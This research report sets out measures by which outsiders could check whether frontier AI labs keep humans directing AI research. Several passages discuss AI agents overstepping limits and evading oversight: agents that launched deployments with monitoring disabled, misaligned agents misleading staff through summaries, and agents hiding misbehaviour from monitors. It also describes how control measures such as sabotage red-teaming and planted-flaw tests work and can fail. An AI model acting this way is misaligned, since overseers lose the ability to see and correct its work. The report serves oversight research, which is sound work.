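# How outsiders could verify that a frontier AI lab keeps humans in charge of its research

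## What it means for humans to direct research, and what outsiders cannot see

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. The research and engineering that goes into building and testing new models is called AI R&D. The labs now give much of this work to AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, such as writing code and running experiments. The labs say people still direct the research, but outsiders have trouble checking this because the work happens inside the labs, often on models that nobody else can use.

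*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI R&D as a cycle of four activities: coming up with research ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, divides the work further, into more than sixty tasks under six headings (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate). These tasks include watching a training run (the long computation that turns data into a model) for signs of trouble and judging whether a promising recipe deserves a larger trial. A sentence like "humans are in charge of our research" covers all of these tasks, and it can easily be true of only some of them.

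### Internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. Labs have their most advanced models before anyone else does, and one of the most valuable things they can do with a new model is use it to develop the next one. Stix and colleagues thought it likely that a growing number of systems would stay internal, possibly for as long as they are in use.

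Rules that take effect when a model is released miss the work it does inside the lab before then. Suppose a lab finishes a model in March, sets thousands of copies to work on its successor, and releases the model in July. A rule that starts at release leaves four months uncovered, and by July the copies may have written much of the successor's training code. Model reports, which labs publish alongside new models, have the same gap. They cover single models at public release, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), and leave out how a lab organizes its research or how much of it the lab has handed to agents.

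The wording of the law may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that "deploy" could be interpreted more broadly than public release in most of them, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use. But even where a law can be interpreted this way, regulators may still not know what happens inside a lab.

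Automation could also, in principle, make research easier to check. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave extensive logs of their work and can be monitored continuously, which few human researchers would tolerate. There may well be more evidence than there ever was for human research, but it is stored on the lab's own computers, and there is far too much for people to read.

### Who does the work, who checks it, who decides

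Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, use the word "handoff" for the gradual transfer of AI R&D from people to agents, and split it into three functions. The first is doing the work, such as writing research code or filtering training data. The second is review, which means watching the agents for harmful behavior and checking the quality of their plans and results. AI monitors, which read other agents' activity and flag what looks harmful, already do most of the watching. The third is decision-making, which has two parts. Direction-setting is deciding which research questions to pursue and which experiments to run. Authorization is approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong, such as a costly training run, a deployment, or a loosening of the controls on the agents.

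A lab can automate one of these and leave another to people. Public evidence that Pistillo and colleagues gathered in November 2026 suggests that agents were close to doing all of the work and were quickly taking over review, while people still set the higher-level directions and made the consequential decisions. There is an economic reason to expect that human role to shrink too. A research process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so once agents do everything else, the remaining human steps limit its speed, and removing each one speeds it up more than removing the one before.

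A hypothetical but ordinary experiment shows how these functions can be separated. The idea is that a model might get better at mathematics if the lab filtered its training data to keep only worked solutions that reach a correct answer.

Somebody has to pick this idea over the alternatives. In one lab, a researcher thinks of it after a disappointing result. In another, a researcher tells an agent to improve the model's mathematics, and the agent lists forty ideas, ranks them and starts on the first. The person in the second lab chose the goal but not the question. (This is not far-fetched. Chan and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases beating human experts.)

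An agent then writes the filter, builds the dataset and chooses the test that will count as success. A researcher may or may not read the code. The experiment runs overnight on small models while an AI monitor watches the agents and alerts a person only if it flags something. By morning an agent has drawn the graphs and reported, in one page, that the filtered data raised the score on the mathematics test by three points. A researcher can rerun the numbers or just read the page, and the lab's records might well show "human review" either way.

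The last step is adoption. The next large training run is expensive, and a senior manager has to approve its recipe, including the filter. She reads the page, sees the three points and signs.

Suppose the filter also removed every example in which the model admits that it cannot solve a problem, and the new model bluffs more than the old one as a result. The page the manager signed contained nothing false, and her signature is real, but nobody asked her about removing those examples. An auditor who counted signatures would find hers but not learn whether she knew what she was approving. Pistillo and colleagues argue more generally that formal authorization by a person may not amount to a human decision. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper says she thinks the labs' plans lead to a situation in which the head of research gets an AI-written report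 on the next generation of models, and another one arrives before she has finished it.

### Three versions of the claim

So "humans direct our research" can mean at least three things, each more demanding than the one before:

- Weak: a person approves every consequential step.
- Middle: the person who approves also understands what the step is, what the evidence for it is, and what could go wrong.
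- Strong: people also choose the direction, meaning the questions the lab pursues and the experiments it runs to answer them.

The manager with the one-page report satisfies only the weak form. This form is the easiest to check, since it mostly requires a list of the decisions that need a human and a record of who approved each one. But the list is missing. Pistillo and colleagues suggest candidates, including large training runs, deployments inside and outside the lab, and shutdowns of agents. They also report that it remains unclear which decisions the labs commit to reserving for humans however capable the agents become. Anthropic, for example, is considering a requirement of human approval for "certain decisions" but has not yet said which.

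The middle form is close to what Chan and colleagues call oversight, which someone has to the extent that they understand the AI R&D process and exercise informed control over it. They distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight a lab achieves, because a lab can employ capable reviewers, give them good tools and still skip the review to save time or money. Checking the middle form therefore requires evidence of what a particular person knew at a particular moment, which is much harder to get than a signature.

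The strong form is what most people would call human-directed research, but labs have no obvious way to record where an idea came from. A researcher who picks the third item on an agent's shortlist is choosing only among options the agent selected.

Choosing the direction of research also doesn't guarantee understanding it. Pistillo and colleagues mention an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and setting the direction was the only meaningful role left to a human. The person who set it may or may not have been able to explain the experiments. People can also carefully study, understand and approve research whose agenda came from agents.

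An approver who really understands a proposal can refuse it, which is an argument for accepting this reverse case, but she can refuse only the proposals that reach her. If agents choose which experiments to run, they also determine which options exist by the time a large decision comes up. A lab could then keep every decision on its list in human hands while its research moved in a direction no human had chosen. Pistillo and colleagues raise a related worry that, once agents set priorities, staff may lose sight of which goals the agents are pursuing and why. The middle form is probably the least a regulator should accept, but it doesn't make the strong form redundant.

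### What politicians and scientists have asked for

Demands for human control have become common, and they rarely specify which of these versions they mean.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, produced an early and unusually precise requirement for human involvement. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, agreed in Beijing in March 2024, rules out AI systems that can make copies or better versions of themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". Read literally, this goes beyond the weak form because it requires people to help as well as approve, though help could be as little as starting the job. The signatories also wanted governments to register large training runs, national rules to be audited internationally, and developers to bear the burden of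 proof.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued six months later in Venice, called for research into how states could verify developers' safety claims, with independent audits, software audit trails and mechanisms built into AI chips as the likely tools. It addressed safety claims in general and did not cover how anyone would establish that a person had approved or steered a piece of research. The 2026 meeting in London concentrated on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, with loss of control among the broader challenges ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

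On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four guardrails for an international agreement, including that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The government's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, but the announcement contains no method of checking. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

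China's president, Xi Jinping, has used nearly the same words as Burnham. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, quotes his call for measures to keep AI "always under human control". The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) contains a weaker condition, that no organization should start fully automated self-improvement of AI without the means to monitor and, if needed, halt it. A lab could meet that condition even if no human chose, understood or approved any individual experiment.

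Several of these texts name auditors, governments or independent experts as the inspectors, but none specifies what those inspectors would examine to tell whether a person made a decision or merely signed it.

### Who is asking, and how a lab's answer could be wrong

The problem predates AI agents. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed that outsiders often cannot assess whether a developer's actions match its stated principles. They proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and arguments. "Humans remain in charge" barely meets this definition. A lab could instead claim that "no training run above this size began last quarter without the approval of one of these five people," which meets the definition but captures only the weak form of human direction.

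Different outsiders need different evidence. A regulator needs detail early enough to act on it. For example, Pistillo and colleagues point out that a plan for containing a dangerous AI system might fail if its drafters assumed that people were running steps that agents actually ran. The lab can give a regulator this detail in confidence, so it need not become public.

A rival lab has a narrower interest. Brundage and colleagues describe a developer who wants to know whether competitors will follow best practices or cut corners to gain an advantage. Keeping people in the loop slows research, and a lab will be more willing to accept the delay if it believes that others are accepting it too. But the rival can't be allowed to see the research itself. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out independent checks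 that don't expose trade secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In practice, a rival would probably have to accept a short verdict from an inspector both sides trust.

Members of the public mostly can't use the raw evidence, so they need a reason to trust whoever has seen it. Brundage and colleagues compare them to airplane passengers, who rely on the laws, norms and institutions behind airline safety and very little on the manufacturer's publicity. Piper thinks the public does not even know that the labs plan to automate their own research.

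Whoever receives the lab's account, it can be false or misleading for different reasons, and the remedies differ.

One problem is that a lab may sincerely report that it monitors all its agents and be mistaken. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, so a report of complete monitoring would have been an honest mistake until somebody noticed. Better measurement inside the lab helps prevent such mistakes, and the lab has its own reasons to want it.

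Selective disclosure is harder to deal with, because every sentence a lab publishes can be true. Labs currently choose what to publish, when to publish it, and which metrics to use. A lab might have a hundred lines of research, with ninety-five under close human direction and five in which agents do everything. It could accurately say that "the great majority of our research is human-directed", even though the five exceptions might be the ones that shape the next model. Pistillo and colleagues warn that aggregate figures can hide fully automated loops of this kind. The remedy is for someone other than the lab to decide in advance what it must report and in how much detail.

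A lab may also deceive outsiders by stating what it knows is false, perhaps backed by approval records that staff filled in afterwards. Better internal measurement and a standard reporting form help little against deception, so outsiders need evidence that the lab cannot edit.

Automated research also makes error harder to tell apart from deception. People at the labs see much of what their agents do through summaries and filters that other agents produce. If some of those agents were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their developers did not intend, they could mislead the lab about who was steering the research, and the lab would repeat the false account in good faith. Even an outsider who was sure the lab's management was honest would therefore not know whether the account was true.

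## Measures that would show who does, checks and decides the research

To test a lab's claim that people direct its research, an outsider has to turn the claim into something countable. If the claim is "humans review our agents' work", someone has to choose a unit, such as each change to the code that trains models, and define what counts as a review. They also have to decide which changes belong in the denominator, because a lab that reviews every change it considers important may be reviewing a small fraction of all changes. The result might be "last quarter, a person fully read 30% of the changes that agents made to our training code". Someone with access to the records could check whether that is true.

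Researchers proposed several sets of such measures in 2026. Epoch AI graded how far AI has taken over each research task, Chan and colleagues added measures of whether people can keep up, and Pistillo and colleagues focused on review and decision-making.

### A list of tasks and a scale from 0 to 5

Epoch AI modeled its list of research tasks on O\*NET, a US government database that economists use to track automation across about 1,000 occupations. O\*NET is far too coarse for a frontier lab. One of its tasks for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's list is much more detailed. Its "run" heading, for example, is divided into monitoring runs, operating the hardware and keeping the systems that serve models to users reliable, and each of these is divided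 into tasks. Epoch AI divided a task further if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also divided work that takes research taste more finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI does such work.

Each task gets an automation level, from AL0 to AL5. The definitions below are Epoch AI's, slightly shortened. The examples are hypothetical and all concern one task, monitoring a long training run.

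| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI is not used | An engineer watches the graphs and restarts the run by hand when a machine fails |
| AL1 | Marginal: occasionally convenient, but doesn't change how the work is done or by whom | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything | A tool highlights odd readings, and the engineer investigates each one |
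| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction, while a human makes the calls | An agent traces a fault to a bad batch of data and drafts a fix, and the engineer decides what to do |
| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer tells an agent to keep the run healthy overnight, and approves its repairs |
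| AL5 | Autonomous: end to end, with little or no human involvement | The agent looks after the run for weeks and nobody checks its repairs |

The step from AL3 to AL4 probably matters most for human direction. At AL3 a person makes the choices during the work, while at AL4 she sets a goal and approves the results. A lab could do all of its research at AL4 and still say truthfully that a person approved every output, which is the weak form of the claim. The scale can't establish the middle form because it doesn't record whether she understood what she approved. The strong form depends on the levels of the "decide" tasks, because people may still be setting the direction if agents lead the coding, but hardly if agents also lead the choice of experiments.

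Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective, and two graders could easily disagree over whether an engineer was "making the calls" or "supervising". Anthropic has applied the scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that one Claude model studied how the lab carried out its tasks and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels, across 378 narrow task categories. Using a model makes it practical to grade that many categories, but an outsider would also want to check the model's grading.

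The list also describes research as people do it today. Epoch AI notes that agents may not need to write a memo of key takeaways if they can share results another way, and that future systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. More immediately, Pistillo and colleagues found that the taxonomy covers decisions such as which experiment to run next, but leaves out safety-critical ones such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. A lab could therefore grade every task on the list without reporting who makes the safety-critical decisions.

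### The oversight gap

Automation levels describe how much agents do, but an outsider also needs to know whether human oversight is keeping up. Chan and colleagues call the amount of oversight the research process needs "oversight demand". The oversight gap is this demand minus the oversight people achieve.

Suppose that in one week agents make 1,000 code changes that each deserve a careful check. The lab's staff have time to check 400 and in fact check 250, because a deadline is close. Demand is 1,000 and achieved oversight is 250, so the gap is 750. The figure of 400 is the lab's oversight capacity. If the lab hires more reviewers, capacity rises, but the gap stays at 750 until somebody does more checking. (Real oversight doesn't come in such neat units.)

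Automation can widen the gap by raising demand and reducing capacity. Demand rises if agents produce more work, make more mistakes than people would, or speed up progress so much that each decision carries higher stakes. Capacity falls if the lab employs fewer researchers, or if those who remain lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they got from writing it.

Chan and colleagues deliberately track changes in the demand for oversight rather than its absolute level. Oversight costs money and slows research, and people differ over how much money and speed they would give up for more assurance. So the metrics can suggest that the gap between demand and actual oversight is growing, but a regulator can't use them to determine how large a gap is acceptable.

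### Fourteen metrics and who holds the data

The Chan metrics fall into four groups: experimental, survey-based, operational and organizational.

The experimental measures come from tests on AI systems. The most familiar is a model's score on benchmarks of AI R&D work, such as replicating published papers. Outsiders with access to the model can measure this themselves, so it depends less on the lab than most of the other measures do. But it shows what a model could do, and the lab may be letting its agents do more or less than that. Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real research hard, such as vague objectives and coordination across projects. And models quickly saturate them, meaning that they score too high for the tests to register further progress. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

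Another experiment gives the same tasks to people alone, agents alone and mixed teams. If the mixed teams outperform both, people are still contributing something. That is evidence that checking improves the results if people mostly check the agents' work, but it isn't evidence about oversight if people and agents work in parallel without interacting.

Oversight red-teaming comes closer to measuring what a regulator wants to know. Testers instruct an agent to sabotage experiments or manipulate results in a sealed-off copy of the lab's research environment, then measure the percentage of attempts that the lab's oversight catches. The test needs a close imitation of the lab's internal systems, so in practice the lab will hold the data and may share only flattering results. Even if the lab reports a high score honestly, agents may behave differently in the real environment, and the score doesn't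 show how often they would try sabotage without being told to.

For one of the two survey metrics, researchers estimate how much AI speeds up each kind of task, including the review of AI output. These estimates are unreliable because a tool's novelty inflates them at first and rising expectations later deflate them. Researchers may also leave out tasks they no longer consider part of their job, which could be the ones agents have taken over.

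The other survey covers high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power (compute) among teams. Respondents would mark whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes. They would also say how they oversaw the AI. The manager who approved the data filter would have had to tick several of these boxes, revealing AI's part in the decision, which a count of signatures didn't show. Chan and colleagues suggest building the survey into the sign-off process for major decisions. The lab would hold the answers, and staff may understate AI's part to protect their reputations.

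Operational metrics are collected while research is under way. Time-tracking software could record what share of the week researchers spend writing code themselves, directing agents, and reviewing the agents' output. A shift toward reviewing would be good evidence of automation. Hours spent on review are also a rough measure of oversight achieved, since the software would record an hour of close reading and an hour of scrolling the same way. Employees may also object to software classifying what is on their screens.

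A more ambitious measure is the retrospective, in which the lab takes a random sample of what agents produced (code changes, analyses, logs of how a training run was monitored) and records whether a person reviewed each item, what defects turned up, when, and how serious they were. Chan and colleagues consider this a direct measure of the oversight gap. But it counts only the defects that somebody eventually finds, and a lab's existing checks may be better at finding human mistakes than AI ones. Labs may also differ in what they count as "human review", from a quick glance to a detailed audit.

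A third operational metric is the number and severity of incidents in which agents tried to subvert real research, for instance by hiding misbehavior. This metric is hard to interpret because the count could fall if agents behave better or if they get better at hiding misbehavior, and a more sensitive monitor will probably raise it.

Organizational metrics require the least new data collection, because labs already keep most of the records. Outsiders can estimate the number of researchers from sources such as LinkedIn. A fall in that number would suggest that research is being automated and that fewer people are left who can check it. But headcount could hold steady or even rise until late in the automation process, because human labor becomes more valuable while a few tasks still depend on it.

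Capital share is the percentage of a lab's R&D spending that goes on compute:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending}} \times 100$$

A lab that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. The share should rise if agents replace staff, but it would also rise, to 89%, if the price of compute doubled and nothing else changed. The share alone is therefore weak evidence of who is doing the research.

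The permission list is the most direct of the organizational metrics. It sets out which actions agents may take, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and what human approval each one needs. A lab that uses agents has to make these choices anyway, so it would only have to write them down. Practice may differ from the list, because staff can grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them.

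Because so much of the data is inside the labs, Chan and colleagues propose different roles for different outsiders. Independent groups could start with headcount and the distribution of compute, which are partly available from public sources. Governments could collect the more sensitive metrics in confidence, including AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Labs could also hire outside organizations to run the surveys with a standard method, which would make the answers easier to trust and compare.

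### Measures of review and decision-making

For review, Pistillo and colleagues propose a miss rate, the share of planted flaws that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers identify. Testers plant these flaws across the agents' activity, for example by hiding a backdoor in a code change. Suppose they plant 200 flaws, the monitors catch 150, and people find 10 of the remaining 50. The overall miss rate is 20%, but the human reviewers missed 80% of the flaws that the monitors had let past. Pistillo and colleagues want the measure to concentrate on the human reviewers because they are the last check when a monitor fails. A regulator should therefore ask for both the overall miss rate and the human reviewers' rate.

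Their second measure of review is how long people take to review and patch a problem. It is the sum of the delays from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to the start of human review, and from the start of review to a fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the lab took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A lab that reported only its reviewers' response time would look excellent in such a case, even though the agent had been free to act for almost three hours.

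The same measure can warn of overload. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers continued at about 50 a week, roughly the pace Anthropic has reported, they would need almost two years to clear them. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, but how much faster is unclear. The measure also leaves out problems that no monitor flags, because no end time is ever recorded for them. And a lab could improve its average by setting its monitors to flag less, or by letting agents resolve flags themselves. Pistillo and colleagues would have labs report separately the flags that agents resolve.

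To measure who sets the direction of research, they combine automation levels with the resources that agents can use without asking permission. The most important of these resources is compute for experiments. An agent that makes code run faster on AI chips might work at a high automation level and still have little influence over what the lab studies, while an agent that can design new kinds of model and launch its own experiments could affect how the next model is trained and tested. The limit on compute has to cover groups of agents that can coordinate as well as single agents. Under a cap of 10 chips per agent, 1,000 agents that pool their allowances would have 10,000 chips. Checking how much compute agents can use without permission would require a reliable record of what the lab's compute is used for.

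Measuring authorization first requires a list of the decisions reserved for humans, which is missing. Pistillo and colleagues would include large training runs, deployments, the choice of which version of a model to develop further, and any decision to delay or pause work on safety grounds. They would add a test of whether the people authorized to make these decisions reject flawed proposals, and a description of every case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision.

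The number of breaches means little without the list of decisions the lab reserves for humans. A lab that reserves three decisions will probably report fewer breaches than one that reserves thirty, and a lab that reserves none can't have any breaches. A regulator comparing two labs would first have to give them the same list.

### How an average can hide a closed loop

Labs may publish their automation levels as a single share. Anthropic, for example, reported that AI led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026. Such a figure can hide what Pistillo and colleagues call a closed loop, a line of research in which AI leads every task.

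Suppose two labs each have ten lines of research, and every line consists of the same ten types of task, from choosing a question to reporting the result. Each lab therefore has 100 tasks, which are weighted equally. In both labs, 26 tasks are AI-led, meaning AL4 or above. In the first lab, these are scattered across the lines. In the second, agents lead all ten tasks in two lines, and the remaining six AI-led tasks are spread over the other eight.

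| | Scattered | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| AI-led tasks in the whole lab | 26 of 100 | 26 of 100 |
| AI-led tasks of each type | 2 or 3 of 10 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Most AI-led tasks in any one line | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Lines in which every task is AI-led | 0 | 2 |

Both labs would publish 26%. In the first lab, every line still has at least seven tasks in which a person does the work or makes decisions along the way. In the second, agents in two lines choose the question, design and run the experiment, interpret the result and go on to the next question. At AL4 a person still supervises and approves the outputs, but no step requires her to make a choice of her own. If those two lines produce the training data for the next model, they could matter more than the other eight combined.

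Pistillo and colleagues ask labs to report the levels for each type of task, but as the second row shows, this can fail to distinguish the two labs. They also ask labs to flag every line of research in which all tasks are AI-led, and here only that flag would reveal the difference.

The lab decides where one line of research ends and the next begins, so it could remove the flag by merging a closed loop with a neighboring project that still has human-led tasks. It could also remove the flag by giving a person one trivial task in the loop. An assessor would need to see how the lab divided its research into lines, and preferably how much compute each line used.

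### Saturation, thresholds and gaming

The easiest figures for labs to produce are the share of code written by AI and the amount of agent labor per human workday, but both measure only quantity. One guess, in a post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, was that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code of very little value. A commenter on another Redwood Research post objected to measuring the fraction of work done by AI at all, since having AI changes which work a company does.

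Code share also cannot exceed 100%. At Anthropic it is already above 90%, so it can rise by less than ten more points, however much more work agents take over. Agent workdays have no upper limit, but the ratio becomes too lopsided to be informative. Pistillo and colleagues mention that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They estimate that one person would need at least 3,500 years of full-time reading to get through the text the agents produced. These figures show how much work the agents did, but not whether people chose the approach or understood the result.

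Better measures would not settle how much automation is too much, and there is no agreed limit. Labs have set their own thresholds, but mostly for other things. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's is for compressing two years of AI progress into one, and OpenAI's is for models as useful as a mid-career research engineer. A lab could be above or below either threshold with little human direction or a lot.

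A fixed percentage would be hard to defend because equal increases in automation don't have equal effects. Chan and colleagues describe a lab that has automated almost everything but still waits for people to provide high-level research direction. Automating this last activity could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. In a lab with 100 tasks, the automated share would rise only from 99% to 100%. Many of the metrics also record automation that has already happened, so by the time they look alarming, there may be less time left to intervene.

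Suppose a regulator required extra inspections of any lab where AI leads more than half of the research. Chan and colleagues expect that labs might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and the boundary between AL3 and AL4 would make this easy. A lab could have an engineer choose between two nearly identical options halfway through a task, then grade the task as AL3 rather than AL4. The lab would not have to lie, but humans would direct the research no more than before. Labs might also overstate automation, since a company that sells AI agents may want them to look as independent as possible.

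Chan and colleagues suggest reading several metrics together, because any single one is weak. For example, a rise in both AI's part in high-stakes decisions and the rate of defects in its work would be more worrying than a rise in either alone. A lab would also find it harder to manipulate several measures consistently than to manipulate one, particularly if an outsider collected some of them.

### Whether automation could improve oversight

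A rising automation level doesn't necessarily weaken human control. Chan and colleagues offer an analogy with programming. Early programmers wrote in assembly language, specifying each step the processor takes. Higher-level languages let them give more general instructions and leave the details to a compiler, a program that translates the code for the machine. Programmers gave up control of those details but could write far more complex software that still behaved roughly as they intended.

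Agents might do something similar for research. If they take over routine coding, researchers would have more time to examine results. AI tools may come to find errors better or more cheaply than people do, and more capable agents may make fewer errors. On this view, a lab at AL4 could be under firmer human control than a lab at AL2 whose staff are too busy fixing code to think about what the experiments mean.

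The analogy holds only to the extent that agents can become as dependable as compilers. Programmers can safely ignore most of what a compiler does because compiler bugs are rare. Agents make mistakes more often, and they can misread a vague request or pursue a goal nobody gave them. Chan and colleagues note that instead of putting the time agents save into oversight, a lab could use it to make models more capable, which would increase the demand for oversight.

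Some of the metrics could help show whether automation is improving or weakening oversight at a particular lab. If it is improving oversight, researchers should spend more of their time on review, and fewer serious defects should reach production even as agents take on more tasks. If review hours stay flat while output multiplies and more defects are found late, the lab is losing control of its research. Defect data will be the hardest to get, because someone must first define what counts as a defect in research, and the lab must track which parts of each result came from an agent.

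## What can be inferred without the lab's cooperation

The labs hold most of the data behind these measures. A rival, journalist or academic without access has to rely on public evidence: how good each new model is, how people review code in public projects, whom the labs hire, what their staff write online, and which failures happen in public. Outsiders can learn more from this evidence about how much work agents do than about who makes the decisions.

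### How fast models improve

Anyone can test released models to see whether they are improving faster than they used to, as they may be if agents have taken over much of AI R&D. But models saturate most benchmarks quickly, so no single test works well for both a model from 2023 and a model from 2026. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. Models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the index can compare two models even if they had few tests in common.

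The statistics resemble those behind standardized exams. For a similar index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly as

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly half the time. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Twenty points is the gap between these two leading models, which were released 14 months apart.

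Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a new record on the ECI. The record rose by 6 points a year until September 2024, when the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) appeared, and by 14 points a year afterward. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The trend predicted about 168, with a 90% prediction range that reached roughly 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention that AI's own contributions to research could be speeding up progress, but caution that this score is one data point.

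A speed-up is weak evidence about who does the research, because several other things can cause one. For example, Epoch AI notes that in the same few months as the 2024 speed-up, labs began using more compute for each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Agents were doing little of the labs' research at the time, so new methods and more compute are much more likely causes than AI labor. The three measures that sped up also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, didn't speed up.

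Some arithmetic shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress depends on research labor $L$, from people and AI together, and on the compute $C$ available for research:

$$\text{speed} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

In this model, at least three different histories lead to the same doubling:

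| What changed | Research labor | Research compute | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor only | 3.5 times | No change | 2 times |
| Compute only | No change | 4.7 times | 2 times |
| Both | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

An outsider who tracks the ECI sees roughly what the last column shows. Even the first row doesn't necessarily indicate agents, since a lab could also get more labor by hiring. One very good idea might also double the speed with no increase in either input.

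An outsider could try to estimate the effect of compute and subtract it. Bogaart and colleagues report that the world's quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have increased about 2.5 times a year since 2024. But the remainder would be very uncertain, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten. Labs could help by publishing their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, but Kaplan (2026) acknowledges in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that they rarely do. Data from inside a lab doesn't settle the matter either. The nonprofit evaluator METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed 80% of that lab's speed-up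 to AI, while Tadepalli argues for less than half.

Steady progress wouldn't show that people are in charge, either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated that if AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. A change that small could easily be lost in the noise of an index, even if a large share of the work had shifted from people to agents. When an Anthropic model appeared to jump ahead of trend in early 2026, Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up with a rival, or an unusually large training run.

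Tests of judgment are more directly relevant to setting research direction. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR on work relevant to AI R&D. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If agents are this poor at open-ended work, a lab has a good reason to keep people choosing the research questions, which makes its claim to do so more plausible. But the lab may have better models internally, and it could also let agents choose the questions even if they choose badly.

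### What public code shows about review

Nobody outside a lab can watch its engineers review code, but many AI projects develop their software in public on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Contributors there submit changes as pull requests, and other people can comment on particular lines before the project accepts them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, used these comments as a rough measure of human attention. (The audits of the title are oral examinations of researchers.)

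Their sample covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026, and counted between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests in each quarter. To find AI-written code, they looked for traces such as the signatures that some coding tools leave. By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of pull requests had such traces, which is a minimum for the share containing AI-written code because many tools leave no trace.

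They also separated out 42 "fleet" accounts, each with at least 300 pull requests accepted in a single quarter. These accounts presumably rely on automation, but the cutoff is based only on volume, so some may not use AI.

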